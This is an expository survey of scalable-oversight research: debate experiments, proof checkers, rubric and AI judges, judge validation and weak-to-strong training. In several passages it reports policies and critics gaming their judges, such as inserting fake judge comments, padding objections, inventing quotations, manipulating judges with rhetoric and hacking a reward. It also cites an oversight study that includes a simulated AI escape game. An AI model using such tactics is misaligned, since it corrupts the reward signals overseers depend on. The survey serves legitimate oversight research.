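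The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each of four mysteries. They then used one of four techniques to rewrite the arguments of either the correct or the incorrect side.

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring the judge on early information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
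| Longer arguments | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

A shift of 8.6 points turns a 50–50 contest into about 59% to 41%. The combined effect of the four techniques is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but none was significant alone. At most about 80 people saw each technique, too few to reliably detect an effect of this size.

Liu and colleagues had also selected the rewritten debates for persuasiveness. Six AI judges read each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They rewrote the rest. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and typical jargon or fallacies might have a smaller effect.

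A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond. The researchers rewrote one side and left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacies or explained the jargon. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies. The longer arguments also contained an additional reason, which a judge may be right to give some weight.

People who noticed the manipulation were less affected by it. The 88 participants who could say which side had used manipulation voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked participants to identify that side only after they had voted, so some may have looked for faults in the side they had already rejected.

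Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap appears larger than the effect of any of the techniques, but speaking order may not explain it. The order was the same in every version of a mystery, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair.

Debate can make judges more accurate on average and still leave them open to manipulation. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so neither had an advantage in style. Liu and colleagues gave one side an advantage. Suppose judges are right 57.6% of the time after an ordinary debate, and a technique gives an 8.6-point advantage to a debater who uses it alone. If only the honest debater uses it, accuracy rises to about 66%. If only the dishonest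 debater does, accuracy falls to 49%, slightly worse than guessing. If both use it equally well, the effects roughly cancel. The figures come from different tasks, so this calculation only shows that the technique's effect is similar in size to the judges' margin over guessing.

Neither study trained its debaters. Training would reward both sides for whatever wins, so they may end up equally good at rhetoric, and its effects on the judge may cancel out. But a debater with a weak case has less evidence to offer and may rely on rhetoric more. If rhetoric helps false answers more than true ones, the effects won't cancel out.

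### When debate gives a better reward

A developer who wants to use debate as a reward needs it to give more accurate labels than the alternatives. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared labels from AI judges on 976 competition programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model solved each problem and defended its answer. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was right.

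The comparison condition was consultancy without the critic. The consultant defended its own answer rather than an assigned one, which makes the setup closer to ordinary RLHF.

The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights a judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last column shows how often judges did their own checking in debates they judged correctly.

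| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. A second consultant didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the benefit didn't come only from more computation. The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, as the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14 with a simpler prompt.

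Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy and 31% in debate, where it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

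Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general ability, and Elasky and colleagues derived the conditions from the same data they use them to explain. A later write-up by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), instead describes a threshold of judge capability above which debate helps. A person supervising a much stronger system will probably meet the condition about the critic. Whether they check the critic's claims depends on their time and skill, and some of the raters who worked with AI assistants accepted wrong verdicts.

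For labelling finished answers, a single critique worked as well as a full debate. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference to the labels.

### Training on the outcome of debates

An improvement in how accurately a judge labels existing answers may not last through training, because the policy changes in response to the judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that didn't change during training. In the main debate runs, they used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

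The policy wrote a solution and then, with different instructions, a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, the policy received a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers also trained a policy on the correct answers to see how much improvement was possible.

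| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, and it is less certain than the statistics suggest, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, while in the baseline it fell after the peak even as the reward kept rising. Under debate, the judge also remained about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is much safer.

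The baseline policy learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in nearly every solution. The policy trained with debate didn't learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The researchers think that debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers also describe a concurrent experiment with a smaller model and easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic also learned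 to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The critic didn't become honest even with a word limit. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because agreeing earned no reward. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, and quibbled over the wording of problems. In another test, the researchers trained a critic against fixed solutions, using the correct answers. It learned to recognise right and wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth, so a critic may recognise an error and still fail to convince the judge of it.

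The team also weakened the judge by making it answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. The baseline policy then learned to fool it faster. Adding one critique made the judge harder to fool, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. With the reply, the policy trained with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. More argument can help in training, even though it made no difference when Elasky and colleagues labelled finished answers. However, the quality of the debates fell, as the critic invented quotations from the solution and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

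Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, as RLHF does with human raters, did not work as well as debate. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that scored one solution at a time, because the judge comparing two solutions preferred some for reasons other than correctness.

Debate training is also slower and more expensive. To keep it stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Their judge was an AI model similar to the policy, and the maths problems all had a definite answer. A research proposal has no such answer, so a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

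### Judges much weaker than the debaters

All these methods assume that the judge can follow the argument well enough to pick the better side. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. For general ability, they used models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect voters' taste for long, formatted answers.

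Language models played four games in which an overseer tried to defeat a system working against it. In debate, the overseer was the judge, who hadn't read the source article. The other games were Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, a search for malicious code hidden in a program, and a simulation of an AI system trying to escape from its developer. The researchers fitted straight lines to the results to estimate the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points ahead in general ability. They let trusted models of intermediate strength oversee one another in a chain and chose the best number of steps.

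| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. Debate appears to do far better than the other games largely because a judge who guesses picks the right side half the time, while an overseer who acts at random in the other games almost always loses. As the gap widens further, the estimated success rate for debate settles at about 50%.

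More capable judges were more accurate on three of the four sets of questions that Engels and colleagues used, but more capable debaters didn't win more often against the judge. This is to be expected when equally skilled debaters argue for the right and the wrong answer, because greater skill helps both. The judge's own ability therefore limits accuracy, and a human judge's ability doesn't rise with each new model.

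## Rewards that do not depend on a rater's verdict

Debate still depends on a judge. Developers can instead compute the reward without asking a person to judge the output. People still use their judgement when they write the statement that a proof has to establish, set the criteria in a rubric, choose an AI judge, or provide the labels from which a stronger model learns.

### Proof checkers and unit tests

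A verifiable reward is usually 1 if an output passes a check and 0 if it fails. The simplest check compares a final answer with a stored one, but stored answers can be wrong, as the physicists' corrected solutions show. A proof checker doesn't need a stored answer. In Lean, a programming language, mathematicians write a theorem and its proof as code, and the software checks that every step follows logically. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for repeated manual checking.

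With a proof checker, no human has to judge whether an argument is valid, a task that is slow and easy to get wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A complete Lean proof can't rest on a sign error like this one. But one mistake caused all three withdrawals, so they don't show how often the manuscripts without code are wrong.

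People still have to decide whether the formal statement says what they meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A policy rewarded for proving it would get no reward, and the developer might notice the mistake. If a misstatement instead makes the theorem weaker but still true, the policy can prove it and get the full reward.

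The Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily think the paper's main theorem had been verified. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

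Checking a statement can take far less work than checking its proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, while the statement of the theorem takes about two lines. But some statements depend on long definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in Lean, the definitions take about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

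In training, a person can check a statement once and then use it to reward thousands of attempts to prove it. The policy must not be able to change the statement, or it could raise its reward by proving something easier. Developers also have to trust the proof checker. Xena mentions a bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. A policy could learn to exploit such a bug.

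Unit tests have a similar weakness, because they define correct behaviour only for the inputs somebody chose. If every test of the median function uses a list of odd length, the broken answer B gets full reward. Random inputs would soon expose that bug, but many random tests can miss a rarer one. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 71% chance of passing 34 random tests, the average number in Wen and colleagues' programming benchmark.

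A developer could ask for a proof that the function works on every list, but would first have to define "works". Under one natural definition, at least half the numbers in the list are no larger than the median and at least half are no smaller. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the broken function returns 3. Three of the four numbers are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller, so 3 meets the definition. The function's output also meets it for every other list of even length. Lean would accept a proof that answer B is correct, and the mistake would be in the definition, which a person had approved.

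### Rubrics scored by a model

No test or proof can settle whether most writing or advice is good, so developers can compute the reward from a rubric instead. *RAR²* (2026), a paper on making such rewards more reliable, gives the usual formula:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and c is the answer's score on it, from 0 to 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes something the answer should avoid.

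Suppose an expert writes three criteria for grading a median function: it works on odd-length lists (weight 3), it works on even-length lists (weight 5), and the answer explains the code clearly (weight 2). Answer A, which is correct but bare, meets the first two and gets 8/10. Answer B, which is polished, meets the first and third and gets 5/10. If the expert forgets the criterion for even-length lists, B outscores A by 5/5 to 3/5.

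A rubric removes the rater's overall impression from the reward, but someone still has to choose and weight the criteria, and the model that scores the answers can misjudge whether an answer meets them.

One problem is that a model may give different verdicts on the same answer. If it passes every answer to a prompt with a probability of 50%, some answers will get a higher reward than others purely by chance. *RAR²* measures this by asking the model for K verdicts on each answer. If φ (phi) is the correlation between repeated verdicts on one answer, the share of the variation in average verdicts that reflects stable differences between answers is

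reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

When φ is 0.2, a single verdict has a reliability of 0.2, and the average of four verdicts has a reliability of 0.5. The method keeps a criterion in the reward only if its reliability is probably at least 0.5. It makes exceptions for criteria that developers want to protect and for cases with too little evidence.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Filtering them out raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 46.2% to 49.7% and the score of a 30-billion-parameter policy from 69.7% to 74.3%. These scores also came from an AI judge, so they show improvement by the judge's standard.

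A stable verdict can also be wrong. When the researchers made the judge always choose its most probable next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but their agreement with experts fell by over 15%. The filter wouldn't remove a criterion on which the judge makes the same mistake every time.

### Errors that rubric judges share

Developers could ask a different model for a second opinion, but this only helps if the two models make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human labels. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much.

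The table shows agreement among one decision model, Jev, and the three language models when they rated material on a scale. The measure is a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Material rated | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
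| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The three language models used as judges agreed with one another more than with people on every kind of material. On assistants' replies, they matched the human label between 39% and 55% of the time, while giving every reply the same score would have matched it 60% of the time.

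When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same developers repeated these errors too. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore improved accuracy by only 2.7 points at most over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. Similarly, nine AI judges in Kohli's experiment were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

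Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. On four of the six kinds of material compared, the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the others. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because the labels average one more rating and so contain less noise. Rao and Callison-Burch also point out that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. But on the essays, raters agreed with each other much more than the judges agreed with them, so noisy labels can't be the whole explanation.

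### AI judges without a rubric

An AI judge can also score an answer as a whole. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two basic versions, in which a language model either compares two answers or scores one. Both were meant to avoid the cost of collecting human preferences for open-ended questions with no reference answer. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers later used such verdicts to train reward models and filter data, and newer judges carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict.

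An AI judge replaces the human rater's verdict on each output, but people still choose the judge, write its instructions and decide whether to trust it. They have reason to be careful. Optimising against AI judges raised approval but not accuracy in Wang's experiment, and the best judge in *TASTE* barely beat chance on research proposals.

AI judges share some of human raters' preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that style affected their verdicts far more (0.10 to 0.76 on the study's scale) than the order of the answers did (at most 0.04). Three of the models favored longer answers, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude favored shorter ones, so the choice of judge would determine whether a policy learned to write long answers.

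Changing only the spacing of a text can change a judge's verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on altered copies of texts. Some copies were reworded without changing the meaning, and others differed only in blank lines, spaces or indentation. On student essays and responses to harmful requests, the judges did worst when only the layout changed. In another test, the researchers inserted violations into 16 records of agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, and the other three judges caught 14 each. Most tests used only ten texts, so these results show that the problem exists but don't measure it precisely.

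AI judges can also miss what a user noticed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult questions. For example, they changed an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database into one to delete all accounts. A model then revised each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for a small Qwen model.

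The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better without showing it the feedback.

| Model that revised the answers | Judge chose the fixed answer, planted errors | Judge chose the fixed answer, real users' complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

Judges could also declare a tie, so these percentages shouldn't be compared directly with 50%. The results for real complaints are less certain, because another AI judge decided whether a revision had solved the problem. Its decisions matched human annotators' well on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

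The judge did worse on Gemini's revisions partly because Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected errors that a strong model had failed to fix without help, which were probably hard for another strong model to notice. In a further test that supports this explanation, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by the small model. It chose the fixed one 88% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, and 72% of the time when it couldn't. A user who has run the command and lost the accounts has information that neither model has.

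### Validating a judge against doubtful raters

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing tests of AI judges focus mainly on alignment with human preferences. Such a test is circular if developers adopted the AI judge because they doubted the human raters.

Suppose raters choose the better answer in 70% of comparisons. A developer measures how often three AI judges agree with them.

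| AI judge | Chooses the better answer | Agrees with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 70% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the raters' | 90% | 66% |
| Makes exactly the raters' mistakes | 70% | 100% |

The developer would pick the least accurate judge. Low agreement with the raters doesn't show that a judge is better than they are either, because a judge that guessed at random would agree with them half the time.

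More careful statistics don't remove the problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. Using at least three people and 50 to 100 examples, it checks whether the model's labels are as good as those of a randomly chosen person, for instance whether they are as close to the majority's. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. The test clearly improves on reporting a raw agreement rate with no agreed pass mark, but it still uses the other people's labels as the standard, so a model scores better if it repeats a mistake that most of them make.

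The standard for testing a judge may also come partly from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own code, tested a judge on 54 items. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness.

Corrections for a known bias have the same problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a judge's preference for length when picking the best answers. The method helped when the human gold labels did not favour length. It made the selections worse on a set of summaries where people had scored longer ones higher, and on a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had ranked. The longer summaries may have been better, or people may have shared the judge's bias. A developer who corrects the judge has to know which, and can't find out by measuring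 the judge's agreement with the same people.

Developers can escape the circle only with gold labels, which are expensive, so it matters how far an AI judge can stretch them.

### How many gold labels an AI judge can save

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's outputs are right. An AI judge approves 82% of a large sample. The developer then gets gold labels for 200 other outputs and finds that the judge approves 80% of them, while only 70% are right. The judge's approval rate is 10 points too high, so the developer subtracts 10 points from 82% and gets a corrected estimate of 72%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, combines cheap AI verdicts with a few gold labels, and its estimates are right on average even if the judge is biased.

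Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much it can save. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. With unlimited verdicts, each gold label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

gold labels used alone. They prove that no other unbiased method does better if it treats outputs as a random sample and has only right-or-wrong verdicts and gold labels to work with. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's outputs (and at least half the time). So 1,000 gold labels and any number of AI verdicts are worth at most 2,000 gold labels.

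The limit comes from the judge's false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for the developer, the judge rejects all 100 wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are correct. The formula then gives a ρ² of 0.44, which makes each gold label worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead catches 50 of the wrong outputs and rejects 50 right ones, each gold label is worth about 1.25.

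The limit holds however accurate the judge is, as long as the evaluated model is at least as accurate, so a high agreement rate doesn't help. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but not above two when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

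Without gold labels, the judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers are right on 80 of 100 questions with two options. Model X gets those 80 right and five more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Because each question has only one wrong option, the judge and X give the same answer on the 15 questions X gets wrong, so they agree on 95 questions in total. The judge and Y agree on only 85. The judge therefore scores X ten points above Y, although Y's accuracy is ten points higher.

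Dorner and colleagues describe cases where the limit does not hold. A judge can save more than half of the labels if judging is much easier than doing the task, such as checking a factorization by multiplying the two factors. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The theorem is also about measuring a model's average score, whereas a training reward uses verdicts on individual outputs. Such a reward can work as long as the judge accepts right outputs more often than each kind of wrong one.

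The same limit applies to people. If the majority of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they evaluate, their labels, however many, can at most double the value of the gold labels. Developers who turned to AI judges because their raters had fallen behind the models would gain little by going back.

Correcting a poor judge's verdicts also takes more gold labels before it is worthwhile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a correction based on the judge's estimated error rates. If the judge is right with probability q on both right and wrong outputs, the correction needs roughly 2q / (2q − 1)² gold labels before it reliably reduces bias. That is about 3 labels when q is 90%, 30 at 60%, and 110 at 55%, though a precise estimate takes many more.

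### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong training keeps the unreliable labels and relies on the model to learn something better from them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, with a small model standing in for human raters. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers first train a small model, the teacher, on gold labels. The teacher then labels new examples, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also train a copy of the larger model on gold labels, which shows how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered:

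PGR = (student − teacher) / (larger model trained on gold labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on gold labels 85%, the PGR is 10/25, or 0.4. A student that only imitated its teacher would have a PGR of 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites the original finding that a GPT-4-level model trained by a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the gap.

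This is possible because the student has already learned a lot before it sees the labels. A large model may have learned to tell working code from broken code during its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate that the developer wants this distinction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory of this for reward models. Other explanations concern the training procedure. For example, training may stop before the student learns the teacher's errors, or a penalty on complicated solutions may keep the student from fitting them. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's labels.

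Weak-to-strong training does not need every label to be right, but people still have to supply labels that point towards the property the developer wants and check whether the student learned it.

Later work tries to recover more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of gold labels to train a network that predicts when the teacher is right. The student then trains only on the labels the network predicts are correct, and does nearly as well as if it had trained only on gold labels. The network bases its predictions on the teacher's internal activations. Developers can't read these in a human rater, so they would have to use other signs, such as the rater's stated confidence or the time taken.

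In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods on a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.5 billion, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for around $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine copies and that the gains vanished in production.

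One possible reason is that the copies could submit their attempts to a server for scoring. Calculating PGR requires gold labels, so the agents could repeatedly see which methods brought the student closer to the right answers. A developer whose raters can't judge the outputs has no such score. Anthropic also reports that the agents hacked the reward in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. It thinks the main remaining difficulty is designing evaluations that agents can't overfit.

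A student may also fail on new kinds of examples. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong reward models on a weaker model's preferences and found that improvements on familiar data can disappear when the preferences in the data change. This matters for RLHF because the policy's outputs also change during training.

The kind of mistake the teacher makes may matter more than how many it makes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues for choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them. A student can learn consistent mistakes but not random ones. In the median function example, the raters' choices fit the rule "choose the better presented answer" more closely than "choose the code that works". A stronger student can learn either rule, and training on the labels alone favours the wrong one.
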